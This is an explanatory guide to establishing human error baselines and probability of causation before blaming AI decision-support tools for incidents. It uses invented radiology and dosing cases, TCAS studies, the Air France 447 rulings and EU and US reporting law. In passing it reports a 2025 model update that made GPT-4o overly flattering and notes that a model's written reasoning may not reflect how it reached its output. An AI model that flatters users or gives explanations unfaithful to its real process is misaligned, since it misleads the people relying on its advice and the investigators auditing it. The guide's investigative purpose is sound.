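# Establishing Human Error Rates Before Blaming AI Decision Support for an Incident

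## What has to be known before an AI recommendation can be blamed

Decision support is software that recommends, ranks, warns or classifies while a person makes the final decision. When someone acts on its output and another person is harmed, investigators have to determine the software's role. To show that the tool made the harm more likely, they need the human baseline, which is the rate at which comparable people in comparable conditions make the same error without the tool. Investigators rarely have this number. Without it, they can still show that the tool played a part in the decision, or that a hospital, airline or military command breached its duties.

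People misread scans, misjudge approaching aircraft and misidentify buildings even without software. If radiologists miss a certain kind of bleed one time in ten both with and without the software, a miss by a radiologist using it is poor evidence against the software. The same miss would be much stronger evidence if radiologists working without the software missed that kind of bleed only one time in a hundred.

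### What decision support looks like

In a hospital, decision support might be software that analyses a head scan, marks any area that resembles bleeding, and perhaps moves the scan up the queue. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report. If the software marks nothing, a radiologist who is tired at the end of a shift may take that as reassurance.

In a cockpit, the recommendation might be a collision warning. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb, to descend, or to avoid one or the other, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Katz (2025) counts TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, among the systems that regulators have accepted. TCAS follows fixed rules and few people would call it AI, but it puts the pilot in the same position as the radiologist, and engineers have measured its behaviour for decades.

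A military command might use a target-list system, which sorts through images, intercepted messages and databases to propose places or people to strike. An officer approves or rejects each entry.

In each of these arrangements, a person decides how to use the software's output before any harm occurs, and that person could have made the same mistake without the software. This makes the software's contribution hard to isolate.

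### Causation, fault and liability

Saying that an AI tool is "to blame" can mean that it contributed causally to the harm, that somebody was at fault, or that somebody is legally liable. The tool contributed causally if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, without it. Somebody is at fault if their conduct fell short of a standard. A hospital that uses an image reader on children when the maker tested it only on adults is at fault even if every reading is correct. Courts decide liability under rules that differ between countries and between civil and criminal law.

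A court can find negligence and civil responsibility without finding the causation needed for a criminal conviction, as a crash that involved no AI shows. On 1 June 2009 ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the crew put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. In 2023 a Paris court listed four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter solely because causation was not established. DW's *France* (2023) quotes the court's finding of "no certain causal link" between the errors and the accident. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports the judge's explanation that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a criminal offence. Both companies remained responsible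 in civil law for repairing the damage.

On 21 May 2026, an appeals court reversed the acquittal and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 on each company. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) describes a wide gap between the civil accident report, which focused mainly on what the pilots did, and the broader chain of causes that the court drew. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. The accident investigators and the two courts considered much the same facts, but they asked different questions and applied different standards of proof.

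Air safety investigators deliberately stay out of two of those questions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and says that identifying them implies neither fault nor liability. It forbids safety investigations to apportion blame and leaves that to separate proceedings. The worldwide standard is *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, quotes the annex's rule that an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation* likewise keeps rights, liabilities and blame out of the National Transportation Safety Board's work.

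The ATSB takes the no-blame approach because it yields more information. Readers of investigation reports don't always accept this approach. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes the frustration of Jean-Paul Troadec, then head of the French accident bureau, that many people had expected his report on the Rio flight to name the culprits. Under international guidance that the ATSB also quotes, marine investigators should report causes in full even where a reader may infer fault.

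Hospitals and armed forces often investigate themselves, which makes it harder to separate what caused an incident from whether someone is to blame. The ATSB contrasts its own work with "just culture" investigations, which operating organisations and regulators generally run. These may judge whether an individual's conduct was acceptable and may lead to sanctions. An investigator in that position has no statute to help keep the causal finding separate from the verdict on the radiologist or officer.

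Investigators still need a baseline even if they leave blame to the courts. *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, quotes Annex 13's definition of a "contributing factor" as something whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or made its consequences less severe. The first half of that definition compares the probability of an accident with and without the factor. An investigator who lists an AI recommendation as a contributing factor to an error because it made the error more likely is therefore claiming that the error was less likely without the tool, and should give some evidence of how likely it was without it.

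Finding one cause does not rule out others. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, imagine a man with lung cancer who has smoked for twenty years and lived beside a busy road. His smoking and the polluted air may both have caused the cancer, so the probabilities for the two can add up to more than one. In the same way, a misleading AI result and a badly staffed night shift can both cause one missed diagnosis, so proving that staffing was a cause does not rule out the AI result.

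### The general question and the single case

Courts that hear claims about drugs and toxic chemicals have long distinguished general from specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, defines general causation as whether an agent can cause a disease and specific causation as whether it did so in a particular person. A plaintiff has to prove both. Studies of groups supply the evidence for general causation, as *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) explains, but the court must still reach a conclusion about the individual plaintiff from that evidence.

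For decision support, the general question is whether the tool raises the rate of harm across all the decisions people make with it, and the specific question is whether it caused the harm in this incident.

Dawid and colleagues show the difference with an invented trial in which 30 of every 100 people who take aspirin for a headache recover, against 12 of every 100 who take nothing. Ann, who has a headache, can use these results to decide whether to take an aspirin, because they give her chance of recovery with and without it. But if she has already taken one and her headache has gone, the results cannot establish whether the aspirin cured it, since she may be one of those who would have recovered anyway. A hospital deciding whether to buy an image reader is in the same position as Ann before she takes the aspirin. An investigator has to explain an outcome that has already happened, so a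 trial that settled the purchase may not be enough to settle the investigation.

The two questions can also have opposite answers. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009), in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, simulated encounters in which an aircraft carrying TCAS met two others at once. Version 7.0 of the system cut the risk of a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, to about 13% of the risk without it. But it also caused some near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened, roughly five times as many as in encounters between only two aircraft. One worry was that a manoeuvre away from the first aircraft could take the pilot into the path of the second. The lower average risk therefore doesn't show what put a particular flight in danger.

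A tool that makes radiologists worse overall will also be in use during many misses that it did not cause.

### One missed bleed, two explanations

Suppose that a man comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a head scan. The AI reports the scan as normal. The radiologist reads it, agrees, and signs a normal report. In fact there is a thin bleed along the inside of the skull, and by the next morning the patient is in a coma. (The case is invented.)

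If the radiologist would have seen the bleed when reading the scan without the AI, the miss is an *induced error*. If she would have missed it anyway, it is an *unresolved error*, meaning the software did not help her find the bleed but did not make her reading worse.

A *prevented error* needs a different patient, one whose bleed the radiologist would have missed alone and caught because the software marked it. The vocabulary comes from collision avoidance, where Billingsley and colleagues call the prevented kind "resolved". For a scan that does contain a bleed, the possibilities are these:

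| | With the tool, she misses the bleed | With the tool, she sees the bleed |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the tool, she would have missed it** | Unresolved error | Prevented error |
| **Without the tool, she would have seen it** | Induced error | No error either way |

When the tool prevents an error, the patient goes to surgery, the radiologist moves on to the next scan, and nobody opens an incident file. An investigator who works from incident files therefore sees the tool's failures and none of its successes, so even a large number of files is weak evidence that the tool does more harm than good.

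The harder problem is telling induced errors from unresolved ones within the left-hand column. The investigator needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in this same case had the radiologist not used the tool. Statisticians treat the readings with and without the tool as a pair of potential outcomes, and the hospital observed only the reading with it. Dawid and colleagues, using Paul Holland's phrase, call this "the fundamental problem of statistical causality". More thorough record-keeping does not solve it. The server logs can show that the AI returned "normal" at 02:14 and that the radiologist opened the result a minute later, but both facts fit either kind of error.

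The investigator can ask her, and she may sincerely answer that she would have caught the bleed. But by then she knows where it is, and a bleed is much easier to see once someone has pointed it out. Occasionally the record holds better evidence. If she had dictated "possible bleed" before the AI result arrived and deleted the words afterwards, the investigator would have her unaided reading of the scan. This would not quite be proof, since she might have deleted the words for reasons unrelated to the AI, but it would be much stronger evidence than her recollection.

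Engineers who test collision warnings can simulate the same encounter with and without the warning system, TCAS, but nobody can rerun the radiologist's night shift. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the version without TCAS the "planned encounter" and checks whether the system failed to resolve a near-collision that was already coming or induced a new one. This comparison lets the aviation studies count induced errors individually. However, the simulated pilot is also software, with an adjustable delay and strength of response, so the count is only as accurate as that pilot model.

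"Without the tool" also has to be defined. As Dawid and colleagues point out, Ann might have taken no aspirin, or three aspirins, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, and each comparison would answer a different question. Perhaps the hospital had two radiologists read every head scan before it bought the software, then let one of them go. The remaining radiologist might have missed the bleed with or without the AI, while the one who left would have caught it. In that case, the software made no difference compared with one radiologist working alone, but the switch to software harmed the patient compared with the old procedure.

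A single case can't show what would have happened without the software, so the investigator has to estimate a human baseline from other cases. Suppose two hospitals use the same software, and each misses the bleed in 40 of 1,000 scans that contain one. At the first hospital, radiologists working alone would have missed only 10. At most 10 of the 40 misses can then be unresolved errors, which the radiologists would have made anyway, so the software induced at least 30. At the second hospital, radiologists working alone would also have missed 40. The software may have changed nothing there, or it may have induced 15 misses and prevented 15 others, which would leave the total the same. The file on one missed bleed could be identical at both hospitals, and without a figure for radiologists working alone, the number of induced misses at either could be anything from zero to 40. Dawid and colleagues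 turn this kind of reasoning into formulas for the highest and lowest chance that an exposure caused a particular outcome.

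## Finding out what the recommendation did in the decision

Before comparing a decision with the human baseline, an investigator has to know what the tool contributed to it. That means finding out what data the tool used, what it displayed and what the person did next. Some of this evidence disappears within weeks, so collecting it comes first.

### What to preserve

An investigator who tests whatever version is running a month after an incident may be testing different software from the one the radiologist used, because an update can change a system's behaviour without changing its name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o overly flattering. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes had combined to produce the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone.

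Ezell and colleagues write about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, but much of the evidence they list is also useful for decision support. They want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs, timestamps, the system's exact version and settings, and a log of changes. When a person made the final decision, the investigator also needs a record of what that person saw and did.

| What to preserve | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
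|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and change log | Which software gave the advice, and whether a recent update altered it | Whether the person relied on the advice |
| Inputs, with their source and time of entry | Whether the tool had correct and current data | Whether a person working alone would have used the same data |
| Output as displayed | What the person could have seen | Whether they noticed it |
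| Stated confidence | Whether the screen presented a doubtful result as a firm one | Whether the figure is accurate |
| Time on screen | The longest the person could have spent on the advice before acting | Where their attention was |
| Overrides | Whether this person tended to reject the tool's advice | Whether they would have rejected it in this case |
| Judgement recorded before the advice appeared | What the person thought unaided | Whether they would have changed their mind anyway |

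The output on the screen can differ from the one in the database. Suppose the image reader calculates a 62% chance of a bleed, but the hospital has set it to raise an alarm only above 70%. The database stores "0.62", but the radiologist sees a green label reading "normal". An investigator who exports only the database may conclude that the radiologist ignored a warning. A screenshot or a copy of the display settings prevents that mistake.

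Some tools built on language models also display a written explanation of their advice. This explanation is good evidence of what the person read, but weaker evidence of how the software reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output.

Override counts mislead unless the investigator looks separately at the wrong-advice cases, in which the tool's recommendation was wrong. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a radiologist rejects exactly those recommendations, she catches every error, even though her 5% override rate makes her look deferential.

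The investigator may not be able to get all of this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes investigators who have the model and its training data, those who have only logs and configuration files, and those who can only send inputs and look at outputs. In its example, the firm using the AI could collect its own logs, prompts and stored documents, but not the model. A hospital that rents an image reader is probably in the same position and will need the maker's help.

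Investigators should first collect the evidence that changes quickly. *AI Forensics* recommends freezing the configuration and taking a snapshot of any database that the tool consults, since its contents may change. Logs can also expire. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and offered some customers agreements under which it stored nothing. A hospital that opens its inquiry after six weeks may find that only its own copy survives, if it made one. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

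The investigator should also record how people were using the tool, which may not be how its maker intended. The model report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has separate fields for intended use and actual use. It also has boxes for suspected contributing factors: the data, the model, the wider system and the setting in which people used it.

### Four ways a tool can contribute

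Similar harms can have different origins. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification would put both in the same category. With decision support, the origin also determines which counterfactual the investigator has to examine.

A tool can *produce a wrong recommendation from sound data*. The head scan in the earlier example was of good enough quality, but the software reported it as normal. The question is whether the radiologist would have found the bleed without a recommendation. Asking whether she would have found it if the software had marked it compares the tool with a better tool. She probably would have, but that shows only that the software failed to help, which is also true of an unresolved error.

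A tool can *pass on wrong data*. A target-list system may work as designed and still propose a school as a target because an old database entry lists the building as a barracks. The investigator asks whether the same bad data would have reached the officer without the tool. Removing the software changes little if planners would have looked up the same entry by hand, but it may change the outcome if they would have checked a recent photograph first. Missing data can do similar damage. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that usually bases its advice on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks its access. Users can't tell which advice they are getting unless the display shows that the data is missing.

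A tool can fail to flag an error that someone else made. Suppose that a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, and the software fails to raise an alert. The missing alert didn't cause the doctor to write the prescription, but investigators need to find out whether the doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist would have caught the mistake if they had not been counting on the alert. Taking the missing alert as reassurance is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's advice, or rely on its silence, against other available evidence. If nobody was relying on the alert, the tool failed to prevent the error but did not induce it.

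Finally, a tool can *change the pace, staffing or checks around the decision*. An officer who used to review ten proposed targets a day with a second reviewer may now review eighty alone. The tool may have been right about the target, and the officer may have approved the wrong coordinates in a hurry. The investigator has to ask whether the earlier arrangement would have caught the error.

The evidence for this last kind of contribution is mostly outside the software, in rosters, written procedures and records of workload. Aviation investigators can look for it with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues summarise. It sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the organisation. An investigator who reads only the server log will find the officer's click but may miss causes at the other three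 levels.

A tool can contribute in several of these ways at once, and the investigator should examine each separately. A recommendation based on wrong data may do no harm in an office where two people check every entry, but a great deal of harm in one that has just dropped the second check.

### Replaying the decision

Two replays help separate these contributions. In one, the investigator reruns the tool with corrected inputs. In the other, people go through the workflow without the tool.

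To replay the tool, the investigator needs the same version, settings and inputs. The investigator should first run it with the original, uncorrected inputs. If the tool doesn't reproduce its original recommendation, something in the replay differs from the incident, and the investigator has to find out what. If it does, the investigator corrects the suspect input, changes nothing else and runs the tool again. A changed recommendation shows that the bad input accounted for the bad advice. If the advice is still wrong, the fault lies at least partly elsewhere.

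Many language models give varying answers to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. The investigator should repeat each version of the replay, perhaps a hundred times. If the original inputs produce the harmful advice in 90 runs and the corrected inputs produce it in 4, the input errors account for most of the problem. If the counts are 6 and 4, the harmful advice was probably a rare output that correcting the inputs would have done little to prevent. Recording the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, can make it possible to repeat a run exactly.

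This replay tests only the software, so it can't show that a radiologist or officer would have acted differently on better advice. It also helps little when the inputs were sound, because there is nothing to correct.

Replaying the workflow without the tool gives more direct evidence of whether the tool caused harm. The investigator gives the same case to comparable people, with the information and time the original decision-maker had, and records how many make the same error. If the error was a missed bleed, for example, ten radiologists are enough to show whether most readers miss it or hardly any do, but too few to estimate a precise rate.

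These people are not the radiologist who was on duty, and they know they are taking part in an exercise. Their results give a baseline but don't establish what she would have done that night. The investigator also has to choose which procedure to replay, such as one reader or the two the hospital used to have.

### A dosing error from start to finish

Suppose that a hospital's software recommends 5 milligrams of a certain drug per kilogram of body weight. A patient receives more than twice the right dose, and the doctors who treat him agree that the overdose damaged his kidneys. (This case is also invented.) The investigator has this log:

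| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:40:00 | Nurse records the patient's weight as 180 kg |
| 22:05:10 | Doctor opens an order and types 400 mg |
| 22:05:31 | Software, version 4.2, displays "Recommended dose: 900 mg", with "weight 180 kg" in smaller type |
| 22:05:37 | Doctor changes the dose to 900 mg and signs |
| 22:05:38 | System releases the order without a pharmacist's check, because the dose matches the recommendation |
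| 22:30:00 | Nurse gives 900 mg |

The investigator starts with the inputs. The ambulance sheet gives the man's weight as 180 pounds, which is about 82 kg, so the nurse entered pounds in a field meant for kilograms. The software correctly multiplied 180 by five to get 900, but the result was wrong because the weight was wrong. The software also did not compare the entry with the 83 kg the hospital had on file from a visit in the spring, so it did not flag the nurse's error.

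The investigator then runs a copy of version 4.2. It recommends 900 mg for a weight of 180 kg, as it did on the night, and 410 mg for 82 kg, so the wrong weight fully explains the wrong recommendation.

It doesn't yet explain why the doctor signed. She had typed 400 mg, almost exactly the right dose, 21 seconds before the advice appeared, and she replaced it within 6 seconds of seeing the advice. This is strong evidence that the software changed her mind. But the 400 mg could have been a placeholder. She might have been about to look up the recorded weight and calculate the dose herself, and would then have reached 900 mg without the software.

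Her earlier orders can help test the placeholder explanation. Suppose that in 46 of her last 50 orders for this drug before the hospital installed the software, she signed the dose she had first typed. The explanation is then unlikely, but still possible, because she changed the dose in the other four.

The recommendation also determined whether a pharmacist checked the order. Under the old procedure, a pharmacist checked every order for this drug. Now pharmacists see only the orders that depart from the recommendation, so no pharmacist saw the 900 mg overdose, though one would have seen an order for the correct dose of 400 mg. Even if the doctor had reached 900 mg alone, a pharmacist under the old procedure might have stopped the order, or might have calculated the dose from the same wrong weight and approved it. The log doesn't show which would have happened, so the investigator needs to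 know how often pharmacists with the same record in front of them would query the dose.

At this stage the investigator can write that a wrong weight produced the wrong recommendation, and that the recommendation probably led the doctor to abandon a correct dose. Whether removing the pharmacist's check also contributed depends on a rate nobody has measured.

### Why an incident report is not a causal finding

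Someone may already have reported the incident to a regulator and named the tool as a possible cause. Regulators set a low threshold for such reports because they want early warning of dangerous products.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

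*Article 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements across countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

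Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident is causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is a counterfactual test, like the investigator's, but a provider can meet the reporting threshold without measuring anything. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition "which otherwise would have been easily identified". The example rests on the assumption that the human error rate is low, which an investigator would have to establish. The Commission opened the draft for comment in September 2025, and its *AI Act* (2025) page gives 7 November as the closing date.

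Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, the alterations to consider include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. An investigator can avoid altering the system by running replays on a separate copy.

Providers are unlikely to owe many reports under this duty before December 2027. Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design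 changes significantly.

Even then, few of the incidents in hospitals and cockpits will fall under Article 73. Where the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, the Act requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Its reporting rules don't cover AI built into aviation products that have their own EU safety legislation. The draft's medical examples help explain indirect causation, but other laws will usually govern the report.

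In the United States, a device maker has 30 calendar days to report information that "reasonably suggests" its product "may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury", according to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* Hospitals have a similar duty. The information can be an opinion, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, so a doctor's remark that the software misled her could be enough. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, tells hospitals to include cases in which a device "may have merely been a factor".

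Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 803.16* (2013), a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that reports in the US device database often leave it unclear whether an event had anything to do with the AI.

If the dosing software counts as a medical device, its maker would have to report the 900 mg order and the kidney damage to US regulators soon after learning about them, even if the doctor had typed 900 mg before the recommendation appeared.

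## Calculating the chance that the tool caused the error

Once an investigator knows what the tool recommended and how the person responded, error rates can help show whether the person would have erred anyway. The relevant figure is the *probability of causation*, the chance that an error made with the tool would not have occurred without it. The error rates with and without the tool are enough to give a minimum for this probability, and occasionally a useful maximum, but hardly ever an exact value.

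### From two error rates to a range

Let *h* be the error rate without the tool, which is the human baseline, and let *a* be the error rate with it. For the missed bleed, *h* is the share of scans containing a bleed that radiologists miss when they work alone, and *a* is the share they miss when they use the software. Each scan belongs in one of four cells, and the letters stand for the share of scans in each:

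| | Error with the tool | No error with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error without the tool** | *u* (unresolved) | *p* (prevented) | *h* |
| **No error without the tool** | *i* (induced) | *n* (no error either way) | 1 − *h* |
| **Total** | *a* | 1 − *a* | 1 |

An investigator can measure the totals but not the four shares inside the table. The probability of causation is *i*/*a*, the induced errors as a share of all errors made with the tool.

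To find the minimum, start with the unresolved errors. Radiologists would make these with or without the software, so *u* can't be larger than *h*. The rest of *a* must be induced, which means that *i* is at least *a* − *h*. To find the maximum, look at the scans that radiologists read correctly when alone. The software can induce an error only on one of those, so *i* is at most 1 − *h*, and it obviously can't exceed *a*. Dividing everything by *a* gives the range:

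max(0, (*a* − *h*)/*a*) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − *h*)/*a*)

The two hospitals each missed 40 bleeds with the software. At the hospital where radiologists alone would have missed 10, the chance that the software caused a given miss is between 75% and 100%. At the hospital where they would have missed 40, it is between 0% and 100%.

The maximum probability of causation is usually 100%. It falls below 50% only if people working alone would get such cases wrong more than half the time. Suppose some scans are so blurred that radiologists miss 80% of the bleeds when working alone and 90% when using the software. The probability of causation is then between 11% and 22%, so the software probably didn't cause any given miss. Except in very hard tasks like this one, error rates alone can't show that a tool probably didn't cause a particular error.

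*Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) derived these bounds for causes and effects in general and showed that any value between them is compatible with the same data. A later paper, *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000), reached them from weaker assumptions and proved that narrowing them requires more data or assumptions. Both papers call the bounded quantity the "probability of necessity". *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proved a single formula that also covers causes and outcomes with more than two values. That could help with dosing software, where a dose can be too low, right or too high.

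### Whether the two rates are comparable

The calculation assumes that people using the tool would have erred at the rate *h* without it. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no confounding". It fails if a hospital uses the tool only for its hardest scans, because *a* will then exceed *h* even if the tool has no effect. Withholding the tool from randomly chosen cases is the most reliable way to get two comparable rates.

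Even a good trial can mislead an investigator if people in ordinary practice choose when to use the tool. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to take the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned to go without it. From the trial alone, the minimum probability that the drug caused a given death is 2/16, or 12.5%. But the man chose to take the drug, and records of 2,000 patients who also made their own choice show that 2 of the 1,000 who took it died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

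According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000. The 28 deaths among people who never took it account for all of those. The two drug users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so it killed both, and the probability of causation is 100%. The trial alone could not show that terminally ill patients avoid this drug when they have the choice.

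Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real records would seldom give such a clear answer. Still, many radiologists can choose whether to open an AI result, and the scans for which they open it may be unusual. An investigator who has both trial data and records of ordinary use should combine them.

### Relative risk and prevented errors

The minimum chance can also be calculated from the *relative risk*, *a*/*h*, which is the error rate with the tool divided by the rate without it. Since (*a* − *h*)/*a* equals 1 − *h*/*a*, the minimum is 1 − 1/relative risk. A relative risk of 1.5 gives 33%, 2 gives 50%, 3 gives 67% and 10 gives 90%. If the relative risk is above 2, the tool more likely than not caused any given error, provided that the rates are comparable and nothing else distinguishes the case.

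The minimum equals the true probability of causation only if the tool never prevents an error. Subtracting *h* from *a* cancels the unresolved errors and leaves *i* − *p*, the induced errors minus the prevented ones. Each prevented error therefore offsets one induced error in the totals, so the true probability is higher than the minimum by *p*/*a*.

Epidemiologists who study poisons often assume "no prevention", meaning that the exposure never prevents the harm being studied. This assumption is much less plausible for decision support, which hospitals buy to prevent errors. For most tools, an investigator should therefore report 1 − 1/relative risk as the minimum chance that the tool caused the error, not as an estimate of that chance.

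### Ten thousand cases, of which five hundred matter

Suppose two comparable groups of people decide the same 10,000 cases, one without a tool and one with it. The group without the tool makes 400 errors, and the group with it makes 350. The tool's advice is wrong in 500 of the cases. In those cases, the group without the tool makes 100 errors and the group with it makes 300.

| | Cases | Errors alone | Errors with the tool | Relative risk | Minimum probability of causation |
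|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 350 (3.5%) | 0.875 | 0% |
| Wrong advice | 500 | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) | 3 | 67% |
| Right advice | 9,500 | 300 (3.2%) | 50 (0.5%) | 0.17 | 0% |

People make 50 fewer errors overall with the tool. But at least 200 of the 300 errors that follow wrong advice are induced, because people working alone would have made at most 100 of them. The tool offsets these induced errors by preventing at least 250 others where its advice is right.

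Suppose that one of the 300 errors injures somebody. The right comparison is between the 60% error rate after wrong advice and the 20% error rate of people working alone on the same cases. This gives a relative risk of 3, so the minimum chance that the tool caused the error is 67%. If the maker of the tool presents only the first row, the minimum is 0% and the tool wrongly looks harmless. The injured person's lawyer might instead compare the 60% with the 4% baseline for all cases, which gives a relative risk of 15 and a minimum of 93%. That minimum is too high because the cases on which the tool goes wrong are harder for people too.

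An investigator therefore needs a baseline error rate from cases like the incident. An average over everything the tool is used for can hide or exaggerate the harm. To find the right 500 cases, someone also has to run the software on the unaided cases, with its output hidden, and see where it would have been wrong.

The same reasoning applies within the 500 scans. Suppose half show thin bleeds and half show large ones. Radiologists alone miss 90 of the thin bleeds and 10 of the large ones, and with the software they miss 170 and 130. The minimum chance that the software caused a miss is 67% overall, but 47% for a thin bleed (80 of 170) and 92% for a large one (120 of 130). If the patient had a thin bleed, we can no longer conclude from the rates alone that the software probably caused the miss.

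Splitting the cases can also narrow the range for the whole group. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates the bounds separately for each kind of case and then combines them, which needs no extra assumptions. Using only the totals for all 10,000 cases, the share of the 350 errors that the tool induced could be anything from 0% to 100%. When the wrong-advice cases are treated separately, that share is at least 200 of 350, or 57%.

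The investigator should match cases on facts that the advice could not have changed, such as the size of the bleed, the hour of the night or a dose the doctor typed before the recommendation appeared. Time spent on the scan is unsuitable, because a reassuring result from the tool may be why the radiologist hurried. Matching on each additional fact leaves fewer cases, so the rates become less certain, and a minimum of 92% based on a dozen scans is weak evidence.

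### The doubling-of-risk test in court

American courts dealt with this calculation long before AI, in lawsuits over drugs, vaccines and toxic substances. The plaintiff in these cases has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury. A relative risk above 2 seems to meet that standard, and the test became known as "doubling of risk".

*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the defence lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, lists many of the rulings. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder after swine flu vaccination, a federal court held that a relative risk above 2 satisfied the plaintiff's burden of proof on causation. The first edition of the manual for American judges gave the same threshold in 1994. According to Schachtman Law, defence lawyers in toxic-injury cases quickly adopted it and argued that a plaintiff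 *had* to show a relative risk above 2.

A relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50%, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't necessarily mean it is below 50%, because the formula gives only a minimum. Pearl gives an example using leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, where fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada had landed. Among highly exposed children there were 30 deaths and 69,130 survivors, and among the less exposed 16 deaths and 59,010 survivors. The relative risk is 1.6. If the groups are comparable and radiation never prevents a leukaemia death, the probability of causation is 37.5% and the plaintiff loses. If radiation protects some children, the probability is higher and could be above 50%.

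*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also concludes that below a relative risk of 2, the epidemiology alone doesn't show whether causation is more likely than not, and courts must weigh it with the other evidence. Not all American appeal courts have accepted the test. In 1999 one rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

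Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raised a different objection, which holds even if the exposure never prevents a case. An exposure can bring forward an illness that would have come anyway. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation made every case appear five years early, then without it the last six cases would have appeared after the 20 years, and the other 18 still within them. A study that counts cases over 20 years would find six excess cases, or 25% of the total, although the radiation contributed to all 24.

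The radiation might instead have caused six cases outright and had no effect on the other 18. The excess would still be 25%, but the radiation would now have contributed to only 25% of the cases. Even with a perfect comparison group, we can't tell these two possibilities apart without knowledge of the biology.

This matters in court because, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes, courts also treat an exposure as a cause if it made the outcome happen sooner. The paper calls it a common fallacy to confuse the excess share with the probability of causation in this broader sense. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* follows Greenland and concludes that plaintiffs don't need a relative risk above 2, except under biological assumptions that nobody has verified for the important diseases.

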